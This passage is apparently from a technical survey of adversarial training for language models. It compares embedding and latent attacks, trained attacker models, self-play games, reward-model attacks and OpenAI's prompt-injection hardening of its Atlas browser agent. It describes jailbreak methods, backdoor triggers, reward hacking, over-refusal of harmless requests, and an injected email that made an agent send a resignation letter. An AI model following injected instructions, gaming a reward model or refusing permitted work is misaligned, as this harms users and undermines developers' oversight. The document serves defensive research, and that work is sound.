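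Xhonneux and colleagues brought the technique to chat models in their methods CAT and CAPO. The adversary leaves the tokens alone and adds a vector δᵢ to the embedding E(vᵢ) of each token in the prompt:

$$x+\delta=\big(E(v_1)+\delta_1,\;\dots,\;E(v_n)+\delta_n\big),\qquad \|\delta_i\|_2\le\varepsilon$$

The perturbation set is therefore a ball of radius ε around each embedding. Within it, the adversary takes steps that make a given harmful reply ŷ more likely:

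$$\delta\;\leftarrow\;\delta+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta \log f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)\big)$$

Goodfellow and colleagues used this step on images, and here the adversary repeats it ten times. Every coordinate moves by exactly α, so in an embedding with 4,096 coordinates one step has length 64α. If δᵢ grows longer than ε, the adversary has to shorten it.

The radius ε is a fraction of the average length of the model's token embeddings. Xhonneux and colleagues used 0.05 for Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B, and 0.075 for Zephyr 7B. For the smaller models Gemma and Phi-3-Mini, the paper's main text gives 0.1, but the appendix lists 0.3 for CAT. The choice matters a great deal, since Gemma models trained with different settings ranged from robust but useless to less robust than the original model.

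This search takes far less compute than GCG, but almost no point in the perturbation ball corresponds to text, and a δ can't add or rewrite tokens as GCG and PAIR do. Even robustness to every perturbation in the ball would therefore not prove robustness to GCG or PAIR. Xhonneux and colleagues mainly set out to test whether robustness to continuous attacks extends to discrete ones.

### Does the robustness carry over to text?

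One study trained five chat models against embedding attacks only and then attacked them with GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR. CAT and CAPO use the same kind of attack but train the model with different losses. Each percentage comes from 40 harmful requests, so one request changes the result by 2.5 percentage points.

| Model | Training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Original | 70 | 12.5 | 27.5 |
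| | CAT | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| | CAPO | 17.5 | 5 | 12.5 |
| Phi-3-Mini 3.8B | Original | 25 | 12.5 | 40 |
| | CAT | 5 | 2.5 | 40 |
| | CAPO | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | Original | 87.5 | 65 | 90 |
| | CAT | 17.5 | 0 | 77.5 |
| | CAPO | 20 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Zephyr 7B | Original | 75 | 60 | 87.5 |
| | CAT | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| | R2D2 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Llama 2 7B | Original | 42.5 | 10 | 0 |
| | CAT | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The paper is inconsistent about some of these numbers. Its bar chart swaps the AutoDAN and PAIR results for the original Llama 2 and shows no successful attacks on Zephyr trained with CAT, and its text reports a 40% success rate for PAIR against R2D2. The overall pattern is the same whichever numbers are right.

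The robustness carried over to GCG on all five models, although none had been trained on adversarial suffixes. The results against PAIR were mixed. CAT made no difference on Phi-3-Mini and stopped only five of PAIR's 36 successes on Mistral, while CAPO brought PAIR's success rate on Mistral down to 7.5%. CAT and CAPO search the same kind of space, so the difference probably has more to do with what the model learns from the attacked inputs, which a later section covers. Part of the difference may be a greater readiness to refuse, since the CAPO version of Mistral answered only 64% of a set of harmless requests, while the original answered all of them.

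To test whether extra training on harmful requests and refusals would have the same effect on its own, Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma and Phi-3-Mini with the attacks switched off. GCG's success rate fell by 2.5 percentage points on Gemma and rose by 2.5 on Phi-3-Mini, a change of one request in each case. The improvement from adversarial training therefore evidently depended on the attacks.

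The attacks didn't have to be strong, however. When Xhonneux and colleagues replaced the ten steps with a single large one on Gemma, GCG's success rate fell by 62.5 points, compared with 52.5 points for the ten-step version. The general-knowledge and reasoning scores were slightly lower. The test used only 40 requests, so the 10-point gap could be chance. But if a better approximation of the inner maximum always produced a more robust model, one step should have done clearly worse than ten.

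The paper also reports a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, and suggests that embedding attacks, which take less compute, could be used in place of GCG. The evidence for this is weak, because the reported p-value of 0.0075 is what a correlation of 0.99 gives with four data points, all of them versions of Gemma trained with CAPO. Other variants of GCG's target model could have an equally strong correlation without PAIR following the same trend, as the results on Phi-3-Mini show.

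The robustness stops somewhere outside the ball. When Xhonneux and colleagues removed the limit ε, the embedding attack drove the loss to almost zero on every model they tested. They did this to check that the training hadn't merely scrambled the gradients that attacks rely on, a common reason defences look stronger than they are. The result also means that anyone with the model's parameters can still get the harmful answer, because they can edit its embeddings freely.

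### Searching in hidden layers

The adversary can intervene deeper in the network as well. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, divide the model into two parts. The lower part f turns the input into activations, and the upper part g turns those activations into an output. The adversary adds its perturbation between them:

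$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

If f only looks up embeddings, this is the same as the embedding attack. When f includes more layers, the adversary manipulates activations that the model has already processed.

The adversary perturbs activations because some failures are almost impossible to find by searching over inputs. Suppose someone has tampered with the training data to plant a *trojan* or *backdoor*, so that the model behaves badly whenever a prompt contains a certain string of random characters. GCG would have to guess the string, and prompts that nearly match it give no hint, because the model behaves normally on them. But the trigger has to change some activations to change the reply. If that change is small enough, an adversary working on the activations can follow the gradient to it without knowing the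 string. Casper and colleagues hypothesise that many failures are easier to reach this way, because hidden layers represent the input in a more compressed and abstract form. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) gives the same rationale. The attacker this training is meant to defend against can't edit activations, so the perturbation is used only in training.

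Casper and colleagues tested adversarial training on hidden activations against failures that the training never included. On photographs, it improved the trade-off between ordinary accuracy and robustness to 18 unfamiliar kinds of attack by 68% more than training on perturbed images did. The gain nearly disappeared on text, where they trained a classifier to detect descriptions of injuries. Hidden-layer training beat embedding-level training by only 1.1% on unfamiliar attacks written by people and 1.0% on trojans. Selection alone might account for differences this small, because they tried several hidden layers and kept the best, an option that embedding-level training doesn't have.

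Their adversary was *untargeted*, meaning that it pushed the model away from the correct output in any direction. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, used a *targeted* adversary, which makes a specific harmful reply ỹ more likely:

$$\min_{\delta_i} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,\tilde y_i\big)$$

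The adversary perturbs the *residual stream*, the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. It does this at four evenly spaced layers, with a separate size limit at each, because Sheshadri and colleagues found that this usually worked better than attacking one layer. It perturbs only the prompt's positions, because the adversary and the model train on different replies to the same prompt, and a perturbation of the reply's positions would not carry over from one reply to the other.

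The table shows attack success rates in per cent on Llama 3 8B. The middle column gives results for refusal training without an adversary, and the last for refusal training with attacks on both embeddings and hidden layers. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the opening words of the model's reply. Many-shot jailbreaking fills the prompt with examples of compliance.

| Attack | Original | Refusal training | With embedding and latent attacks |
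|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6 | 0 | 0 |
| PAIR | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Prefilling | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| GCG | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0 |

Refusal training alone made the model more vulnerable to PAIR, and adding the adversary reversed this. The table doesn't separate out the hidden layers' contribution, because its last column adds two kinds of attack. But Sheshadri and colleagues ran the embedding attacks separately on Llama 2 7B, and there adding the latent attacks gave the best average robustness. Training with the untargeted adversary protected the model about as well as training with the targeted one against some attacks, but much less well against others.

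The absolute success rates are uncertain and may be lower than reported. Sheshadri and colleagues read the replies and estimated that in some cases most of the "successful" attacks were errors by the automatic judge. But they still found ways to jailbreak the trained Llama 3 by hand.

### States that no prompt produces

The freedom that lets a latent adversary reach a hidden trojan also lets it reach activations that no prompt could cause. Casper and colleagues acknowledge this and see that freedom as the source of the method's potential, because the search can go beyond failures that developers already know how to trigger.

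Let B be the ball of activations that the adversary may reach from a given prompt, and S the set of activations that some prompt actually produces. Then

$$\max_{h\in B\cap S} L(g_\theta(h))\;\le\;\max_{h\in B} L(g_\theta(h))$$

If training makes the right side small, the left side is small too, so every prompt whose activations fall inside B is safe. As with any perturbation set, this guarantee requires finding the exact maximum, which ten or so gradient steps don't do, and it doesn't cover anything outside B. A long role-playing jailbreak may well produce activations far from those of the plain request.

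If the right side stays large, the developer can't tell whether there is a real problem. The worst point in B may be a combination of activations that never occurs, in which case training weakens the model's ordinary abilities in order to fix a failure that no user could trigger. Strictly speaking, nearly all points in B never occur, because the ball is continuous and there are only finitely many prompts of a given length. In practice, the training carries over to real prompts if the points the adversary picks are close enough to real activations.

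Casper and colleagues clipped each perturbed activation to the range of the unperturbed activations in the current batch. This rules out extreme values but still allows unrealistic combinations of ordinary ones, just as a height and a weight can each be within the normal range even if no person has both.

### Simulating jailbreaks from the inside

Rather than search a whole ball, a developer can try to work out what jailbreaks do to the activations and imitate it. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, start from earlier evidence that refusal depends heavily on one direction in the residual stream, the *refusal feature*. The usual estimate of this direction is the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones:

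$$r=\mathbb{E}[h_{\text{harmful}}]-\mathbb{E}[h_{\text{harmless}}]$$

Removing the feature from an activation, or *ablating* it, in its simplest form means subtracting the part that lies along r:

$$h'=h-\frac{r^\top h}{\|r\|^2}\,r$$

Without the feature, the model has trouble recognising that it should refuse. Yu and colleagues argue that different jailbreaks share this mechanism, and that ablation approximates the worst perturbation an adversary could make. Their method, ReFAT, therefore ablates the feature during training and teaches the model to refuse without it. A formula gives the perturbation, so ReFAT needs no step-by-step search. Yu and colleagues report that it made three models significantly more robust to a wide range of attacks, with considerably less computation than earlier adversarial training.

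The method assumes that jailbreaks share one mechanism. Ablating the refusal feature doesn't simulate an attack that gets a harmful answer while leaving that feature intact, for instance by splitting the request into pieces that each look harmless.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Beyond the Support*, make the opposite assumption and look for many different directions. Their inner adversary begins with the activations of a harmful request that the model refuses, h_r, and adds a vector of fixed length R in one of K directions:

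$$h^{\text{adv}}=h_r+R\,v,\qquad v\in\{v_1,\dots,v_K\}$$

The adversary learns the directions without any examples of jailbreaks. It searches for directions that cause a large, consistent change at a later layer when added at an early one, and it penalises directions that resemble each other. Many of the learned directions act like jailbreaks. For a given request, an average of 62 out of 128 directions produced a harmful answer from Llama 3 8B, 75 from Qwen 2.5 7B and 94 from Mistral 7B.

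Chen and colleagues don't retrain the model itself on these states. They train a small separate network that corrects the model's activations while it is running. The network gives each activation h a score f(h), which should be high in regions where the model refuses, and the correction moves h uphill in several steps:

$$h\;\leftarrow\;h+\eta\,\nabla f(h)$$

Here η is the step size. The scoring network is the outer learner in the resulting min-max problem. The inner adversary searches for jailbroken states where the score is nearly flat, so that the correction would barely move them. The outer step then makes the score steep around those states and keeps it flat around the activations of ordinary prompts, which should stay unchanged.

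Chen and colleagues compared their method with Sheshadri and colleagues' latent training. The harm figures are StrongREJECT scores, expressed as percentages and averaged over six kinds of jailbreak. The other figures are refusal rates on safe requests that sound dangerous.

| Model | Harm: original | Harm: latent training | Harm: simulated jailbreaks | Wrong refusals: latent training | Wrong refusals: simulated jailbreaks |
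|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 14.9 | 5.1 | 4.0 | 38.4 | 16.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 59.7 | 6.7 | 5.3 | 32.3 | 20.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 33.3 | 5.8 | 4.5 | 28.3 | 23.3 |

The improvement in safety over latent training is slight, and most of the advantage is fewer wrong refusals. The original models wrongly refused between 1.7% and 7.4% of these requests, so the increase in wrong refusals is still considerable. The comparison is also between two kinds of defence, retraining and a correction that leaves ordinary activations unchanged. The correction may cause fewer wrong refusals regardless of how the adversary searches.

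Chen and colleagues tried to measure whether the simulated activations resemble those of real jailbreaks. For each kind of attack, they collected real activations and found the ten directions along which they vary most. They calculated what share of a simulated activation's squared length lies in the space those directions span, and averaged this share over the 20 best-matching simulated activations. This overlap grew during training for all six attacks, while the harm score fell. When they removed the adversarial part of the search, the overlap hardly grew and the defence was weaker. When they had the adversary aim for a fixed affirmative opening, much as GCG does, the overlap grew for only some of the attacks and soon levelled off.

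This is some evidence that a search inside the model can reach realistic states, and that a single target text makes the search too narrow. But the score uses only the 20 best matches, so the remaining simulated states could be as unrealistic as before. It also doesn't measure how much of the range of real jailbreaks the simulated ones cover. Chen and colleagues call the measure a proxy, not a causal proof.

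### Combining discrete and continuous attacks

Discrete attacks produce only real prompts, but they are slow, so the model trains on few of them. Continuous attacks are fast, but they stay close to the embeddings of the original request, and jailbreaks that rewrite the request lie far away. One remedy is to rewrite the request first and then perturb the embeddings of the rewritten version, so that the fast search explores the area around a prompt an attacker might really use.

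*MixAT* (2025) reports that training on both continuous and discrete attacks makes models significantly more robust than earlier methods did. Its experiments indicate that models generalise less well when trained only on continuous perturbations or on a limited set of discrete attacks, and that the combined method works against a wide range of attacks and on large models. The paper attributes the improvement to broader coverage of the space of possible attacks. This explanation fits the results for CAT, which stopped most GCG suffixes but left PAIR's rewritten prompts almost as effective as before on two of the five models. It also fits the results for R2D2, which trained on real suffixes and was also weak against PAIR.

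## What changes when the adversary is itself a trained language model?

GCG starts a new search for every prompt. A developer can instead train a second language model to write attacks. The training takes a lot of computation, but afterwards each attack takes only as long as writing a sentence. Let c be the cost of searching for one prompt, C the cost of training the generator and c′ the cost of one generated prompt. The generator is cheaper for N prompts once

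$$N > \frac{C}{c-c'}$$

Suppose GCG takes 20 minutes per prompt (c), the generator takes 1.5 seconds per prompt (c′), and training the generator takes ten hours (C), a figure invented for illustration. The generator then takes less total time than GCG after about 30 prompts, and adversarial training needs thousands. The saving shrinks if the developer has to retrain the generator often because the target model keeps changing.

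Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrompter*, trained a generator of this kind. It reads a harmful request x and writes a suffix q(x), and training lowers

$$\ell_{\text{target}}\big(y\mid x,q(x)\big)+\lambda\,\ell_{\text{text}}\big(q(x)\mid x\big)$$

The first term is GCG's loss for the agreeable opening y, with the most weight on the earliest words. The second is low when an ordinary language model assigns the suffix high probability, so minimizing it keeps the suffix readable. One resulting suffix was "as part of a lecture".

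Gradients can't pass through the choice of discrete tokens, and an attempt at reinforcement learning didn't produce an effective attacker, so the generator was trained by alternating two steps. First, a search starts from the generator's suggestions, finds better suffixes, and stores them in a *replay buffer*, a pool of past examples. The generator then trains on samples from the buffer, which makes its next suggestions a better starting point. The search needs the target's output probabilities but not its gradients. After training, the generator wrote a suffix in one to two seconds, about 800 times faster than earlier methods.

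The target model stayed fixed throughout. Fine-tuning it afterwards on generated attacks made it more robust to the AdvPrompter attack and kept its general-knowledge scores high. To continue, a developer would train a new generator against the improved target, then the target against the new generator, and so on. Each side would train against a fixed opponent, and this process can cycle, as with Balcan and colleagues' linear classifiers.

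### One model in both roles

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trains the attacker and defender at the same time. Its method, Self-RedTeam, uses a single model for both roles. As attacker, the model rewrites a seed request, aiming to make a harmful one stealthier or a harmless one look suspicious while keeping it harmless. As defender, it sees only the rewritten prompt and replies. In each role, it first writes out reasoning that the other role doesn't see.

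A classifier called WildGuard then labels the prompt and the reply as harmful or harmless, and labels whether the reply is a refusal. The defender earns reward for harmless replies, for refusing harmful prompts and for answering harmless ones. The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's, so the game is *zero-sum*. Reinforcement learning makes outputs with high rewards more likely, and a single update trains both roles. Smaller rewards, outside the zero-sum part, encourage the right format and keep the attacker's prompt close in meaning to the seed.

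Liu and colleagues prove that if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, the defender is safe on every prompt. In their proof, the defender gets a reward of −1 for an unsafe reply and at least 0 for any safe reply, including a refusal. If some prompt drew an unsafe reply, the attacker could send that prompt every time, and the defender would always get −1. The defender would then do better by refusing everything, so the two strategies couldn't have been an equilibrium.

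The theorem does not guarantee that training reaches an equilibrium, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, and "safe" means safe according to the judge. It also assumes that the defender gives one fixed reply to each prompt, whereas chat models usually sample their replies. With sampling, the same argument shows only that the *average* reward on each prompt is at least 0. On a prompt that the attacker never sends, an equilibrium defender could give a harmful reply (−1) half the time and an excellent one (+1) the other half.

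The training game reduced the attack success rate of WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct from 74.2% to 37.2%. The rate was 50.5% for a defender trained on fixed prompts with the same supplementary fine-tuning. The game also reduced the success rate of the PAIR attack from 21.8% to 10.8%. X-Teaming, an attack that plans a conversation over several turns, only dropped from 76% to 66%, perhaps because the training game lasts a single turn.

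### Two models with different goals

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, object to using one model as both attacker and defender. They argue that a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted is necessarily unsafe as a defender. Sharing parameters also mixes the updates for opposing goals, which can make the attacker too conservative. Their method, AdvGame, trains two separate models simultaneously. In the Llama experiments, the attacker had to be a version of Llama with its refusals removed, because the ordinary version refused to write attacks.

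They also reject the zero-sum rewards. In AdvGame, the defender should *deflect* a harmful request, which means offering safe information on a neighbouring subject, and comply with a harmless one. Suppose a judge scores three replies to a harmful request:

| Reply | Deflection | Compliance | Zero-sum attacker's reward | AdvGame attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe deflection | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
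| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful instructions | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A zero-sum attacker gains as much when the model outputs gibberish as when it gives harmful instructions. Confusing a model is easier than getting it to help, so the attacker would learn to confuse it. AdvGame instead rewards the attacker for compliance on harmful seeds and for deflection on harmless ones, so gibberish earns it nothing on either. Robey and colleagues set a similar requirement for images, that the adversary's objective pick out real failures. The problem is less serious for Self-RedTeam, because its classifier would presumably label gibberish as neither harmful nor a refusal. The attacker would then get only part of the reward on a harmful seed and none on a harmless one.

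One training step of AdvGame goes as follows:

1. The attacker writes two versions of each seed.
2. A judge checks whether each version keeps the seed's meaning. Versions that don't go no further.
3. The defender writes two replies to each remaining version. It sees neither the seed nor its label.
4. The judge picks the better reply, by deflection if the seed was harmful and by compliance if it was harmless.
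5. The judge compares the winning replies to the two versions by the opposite criterion, which decides the better attack. If only one version kept the meaning, that version wins.
6. Both models train to make the winners more likely and the losers less likely.

Paulus and colleagues use comparisons because language models are better at choosing between two replies than at giving consistent scores. The defender's loss, known as *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), is

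$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Here y_w is the winning reply, y_l is the losing reply, π is the model in training, π_ref is the model before training, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The loss starts at log 2, about 0.69. With their setting of β = 0.1, doubling the winner's probability and halving the loser's lowers the loss to 0.63. The attacker's loss has the same form, with prompts in place of replies.

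The reference model also keeps the attacker's prompts close to ordinary text. Paulus and colleagues accept that this leaves out attacks like GCG, and suggest a separate filter for improbable text should catch those.

They show that an idealised version of the game has exactly one equilibrium. The best reply to a prompt doesn't depend on how often the attacker sends it, so the best defender is the same whatever the attacker does, and the attacker responds to that defender. But the ideal defender knows the original seed and can adjust its reply to each prompt separately. A real defender has to infer the intent from the prompt, and its parameters affect its replies to every prompt. Training on one attack can therefore undo the defence against another, so how often the attacker uses each prompt matters a great deal.

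### How well it worked

The table gives the percentages Paulus and colleagues measured for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. TAP is a relative of PAIR that explores several lines of attack in a tree. "AdvGame's attacker" had ten attempts per request. The last row is the share of harmless but suspicious-looking WildJailbreak requests that the model answered.

| | Qwen: original | Qwen: Self-RedTeam | Qwen: AdvGame | Llama: original | Llama: Self-RedTeam | Llama: AdvGame |
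|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 45.0 | 37.2 | 7.2 | 42.5 | 23.7 | 9.1 |
| TAP | 48.8 | 40.3 | 10.0 | 49.0 | 34.5 | 12.8 |
| GCG | 61.6 | 23.4 | 25.3 | 42.8 | 25.3 | 24.4 |
| AdvGame's attacker | 55.6 | 40.9 | 11.3 | 34.4 | 15.9 | 9.7 |
| Harmless requests answered | 100.0 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 98.8 | 72.8 | 69.9 |

AdvGame protected much better than Self-RedTeam against readable attacks and about as well against GCG. But "Do Anything Now" prompts, which people share online to talk a model out of its rules, still succeeded 42.0% of the time on the trained Llama model, down from 49.3%. AdvGame's attacker is also useful by itself, since it beat PAIR and TAP on the original Qwen model without any search at attack time.

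It isn't clear how much of the advantage comes from abandoning the zero-sum game. AdvGame ran on 16 H200 processors for up to 48 hours, while Liu and colleagues used four for two to four hours. That is up to 768 processor-hours against at most 16. AdvGame's judges were also larger, with 32 or 70 billion parameters compared with WildGuard's 7 billion. The main ablations vary the attacker's training, the type of judge and how the models generate training examples, but not the reward structure.

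The case for training the attacker at all is stronger than the case for training both sides at every step. When Paulus and colleagues taught the attacker the required format but didn't train it to break the defender, the defender ended up less safe. Liu and colleagues' comparison with fixed prompts also supports training the attacker. Neither result shows whether taking turns, with enough rounds, would work as well as training both at every step.

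### How these games go wrong

An attacker that has found one successful tactic gains nothing by looking for another, so its success rate stays high while its prompts become more alike. Liu and colleagues saw this when they trained an attacker against a fixed defender. It kept proposing disinformation campaigns whatever the seed was about, and 86.3% of its attacks used just one of 35 listed tactics. When the defender was trained too, that tactic stopped working. No tactic then exceeded 30% of attacks, and the effective number of tactics, which gives little weight to rare ones, rose from 1.9 to 4.6. This is an improvement, but still a narrow range for a worst-case search.

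The players can also cycle, as in the xy game earlier. The rewards would swing back and forth, and attacks that had stopped working would work again. Reward curves alone aren't enough to tell this from noise. A better check is to save old versions of the attacker and run them against the current defender. The evidence from AdvGame is indirect. A variant trained on numerical scores with the GRPO algorithm had large swings in reward and ended with lower rewards than the DPO version. AdvGame's remedy is to generate prompts and replies with a moving average of each model's recent parameters. If the parameters circle, their average stays nearer the centre. On Qwen, training without the averaging gave lower rewards and a less safe defender. Paulus and colleagues suggest that a model using only its latest parameters may overfit to recent changes. That would fit cycling, but averaging also reduces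 ordinary noise.

If the models learn to exploit the judge, rewards rise while results on independent tests get worse. This happened in AdvGame when the judge scored replies one at a time. Both players' curves looked better than with pairwise comparisons, yet the final defender was less safe and less capable. The curves for the two runs were computed with different judges, so the apparent gain meant little. Pairwise judging helped here, though Paulus and colleagues don't claim it always will.

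The attacker can also exploit the judge by changing the subject. Suppose the seed asks for a bread recipe and the attacker asks about tyres instead. The defender gives a good answer about tyres, but the judge compares it with the bread request and classifies it as a deflection, so the attacker wins. Paulus and colleagues hide the rewritten prompt from the judge because an attacker could use it to exploit the judge. They therefore need the separate check on meaning in step 2. In Liu and colleagues' runs against a fixed defender, the attacker's rewrites did drift markedly from the seeds' intent.

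Liu and colleagues also tested whether their gains depended on WildGuard. They trained one defender with a different judge, Qwen3Guard, and it did better than the WildGuard-trained defender on 8 of 11 measures. Attack success also fell when measured by judges that weren't used in training. So the defender probably hadn't just learned WildGuard's quirks, although these tests can't rule out mistakes that all the judges share.

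Finally, the defender can learn to refuse everything. Harmful replies fall to almost zero while refusals of harmless prompts climb, so a developer who logs only the harmful replies will mistake this for success. Both methods include harmless seeds and reward the attacker for getting the defender to refuse them. This worked well on Qwen, but results on Llama are mixed, so harmless seeds evidently don't guarantee a sensible balance, even when half the game uses them. Liu and colleagues report that their Llama model answered 93.6% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts, but only 52.8% in a version without private reasoning. Paulus and colleagues trained Llama with the published Self-RedTeam code, used GPT-4o as the judge and got 72.8%. Their own method did slightly worse, and its GRPO variant answered 45.6%.

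### Attacking the reward model

A fixed judge is a weak point in any such game, and developers face the same problem when they train ordinary chat models. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a *reward model* learns to predict which replies people prefer, and developers train the chat model to get high scores from it. This makes the chat model an adversary of the reward model, even if no one intends it. Finding bad replies that still score well is called *reward hacking*.

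Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, look for such replies before the chat model does. Their method, Adv-RM, trains an attacker by reinforcement learning to write replies that one reward model likes and another dislikes. For a reply y to prompt x, the attacker's reward is

$$R_1(x,y)-\lambda R_2(x,y)\quad\text{if } R_1(x,y)>T(x)$$

and a lower amount otherwise. R₁ is the score from the reward model under attack, R₂ the score from the second model, and T(x) the average score that R₁ gives to normal replies. The weight λ is large, around 10. With λ = 10, a reply with scores of 1 and −2 earns the attacker 21, while one with scores of 2 and 1.8 earns −16, so the attacker avoids replies that both models consider good.

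Human judges agreed that the attacks had worked in 100% of cases against Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, 83% against Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward and 79% against Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, with 50 samples each. No other method tested exceeded 24%. The flaws were surprisingly crude. The Skywork model gave high scores to replies that merely repeated the prompt, the 70B model to long replies with nonsense in the middle, and the 340B model to text without punctuation. Automatic judges missed many of these failures. Llama 405B rated only 24% of attacks on the 70B model as successful, whereas human judges rated 83% as successful. A defender that trains against an automatic judge could presumably benefit from similar errors.

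Bukharin and colleagues repair the reward model by pairing each adversarial reply with a normal one, marking the normal one as preferred and retraining from scratch. This needs no new human labels. After two rounds their attack no longer succeeded, and chat models could train against the repaired reward model for two to three times as many steps before their quality declined. The procedure took about three times as much computation as ordinary RLHF.

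The attacker's repetitiveness is a problem here as well. About 1,000 adversarial examples gave the best results, and adding more made the chat model worse, which Bukharin and colleagues attribute to a lack of variety. The search also misses any bad reply that both reward models score highly. The attack failed after two rounds, but that is evidence of robustness only to that attack. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, point out that Adv-RM was never tested against standard attacks such as token swaps.

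Tamber and colleagues instead combine training on small typing errors, token swaps chosen by gradient, perturbed embeddings and inserted irrelevant text. They report that the combination gives stronger robustness than single methods and reduces reward hacking. Reward models suit this work because failure is easy to define. An attack succeeds if it edits a reply that people rejected so that it scores higher than the one they chose, so nobody has to judge how harmful a text is.

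### Training a browser agent against an automated attacker

*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how OpenAI uses a trained attacker on a commercial product, the agent in its Atlas browser. The agent reads web pages and clicks and types on the user's behalf. In a *prompt injection*, someone hides instructions in a page or an email that the agent will read. The agent should ignore those instructions and continue the user's task. Refusing the whole task would also be a failure, because the user has done nothing wrong.

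OpenAI trained the attacker with reinforcement learning from its own successes and failures. In statements quoted by ITPro, the company says it continuously trains new versions of the agent against "our best automated attacker" and prioritizes attacks that currently succeed. Prioritizing those attacks makes the training an approximate search for the worst case, much like the soft maximum.

The attacks can be far longer than a jailbreak prompt. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas*, the attacker can steer an agent through harmful tasks that take tens or hundreds of steps. In one demonstration, the attacker placed a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the agent later went through the inbox to write an out-of-office reply, it instead sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter. OpenAI said it had trained the latest version of the agent directly against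 attacks like this.

These statements show that a large developer considers the method worth using, but they don't include attack success rates before and after training, the attacker's search budget, or a measure of how well the agent still does its ordinary work. They also don't specify whether the agent and attacker learn together, as in AdvGame, or take turns. OpenAI doesn't expect the process to end in a safe equilibrium. Fortune (2025) quotes the company comparing prompt injection to scams and calling it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI's stated plan is to keep finding new attacks and training against them quickly.

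## What is the model trained to say, and what does that do to its helpfulness?

Once the inner adversary has found a prompt that breaks the model, the developer has to decide how to train the model to respond to it. Refusal is the obvious choice, but a model trained to refuse may learn to recognise harmful requests, to repeat one fixed sentence, or to turn down anything phrased as a command.

### The three terms of the loss

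Xhonneux and colleagues train CAT with the two-part loss described earlier, plus weights and a third term:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\alpha_t\log f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)+\alpha_a\log f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)-\alpha_u\log f_\theta(u\mid b)$$

The *toward* term rewards the refusal y, which is always "Sorry, I can't do that", and the *away* term penalises the harmful reply ŷ. The added *utility* term trains the model to give the reply u to an ordinary prompt b from the retain set. The three terms have weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 1 respectively, and the training data contain seven ordinary examples for every harmful one.

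Without the toward term, the loss on harmful prompts penalizes only one specific reply, so the model could satisfy it with gibberish or with the same instructions in different words. Without the away term, a model that refuses 90% of the time and otherwise gives the harmful reply has a toward loss of only about 0.1, even though an attacker could soon get that reply by repeating the prompt. *HarmBench* found the utility term necessary because it guards against the trivial solution of refusing everything.

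The away term can also be too strong, because a logarithm has no lower bound. Reducing the harmful reply's probability from 0.1% to 0.0001% lowers the loss by 6.9, the same amount as raising the refusal's probability from 0.1% to 100%, which matters far more. In early experiments, Xhonneux and colleagues saw the away term dominate training, and the affected models generally stopped answering harmless requests. The toward term caused similar problems.

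They therefore gave both terms a cut-off. When a term's value L′ falls below a threshold c, CAT replaces it with

$$0.999\,c+0.001\,L'$$

This replacement shrinks the gradient to a thousandth of its size, so further progress on that term hardly affects the parameters. The threshold is usually −5 for the away term, which corresponds to a probability of 0.7%, and 0.5 for the toward term, which corresponds to 61%. The published formula applies the replacement above the threshold, but the accompanying explanation applies it below, and only the latter would prevent over-training. Xhonneux and colleagues also tried an away term based on log(1 − f), which levels off as the harmful reply becomes unlikely. With this term, they found no settings that made the model robust and kept it useful.

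Hu and colleagues changed this recipe for their method, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), which runs embedding attacks on prompts sampled from a diffusion language model. They removed the cut-offs, which they say improved robustness, and replaced the utility term with a penalty on the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* from the original model:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

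Here p gives the original model's probabilities for the next token v, and q gives those of the model in training. The divergence is zero when the two agree and grows as they differ more. Suppose the original model starts an answer with "Paris" 60% of the time and "The" 40% of the time, and the reply in the retain set starts with "Paris". CAT's utility term would train the model to imitate the dataset, pushing "Paris" towards 100%, whereas the KL penalty preserves the model's original behaviour because it is lowest at 60% and 40%.

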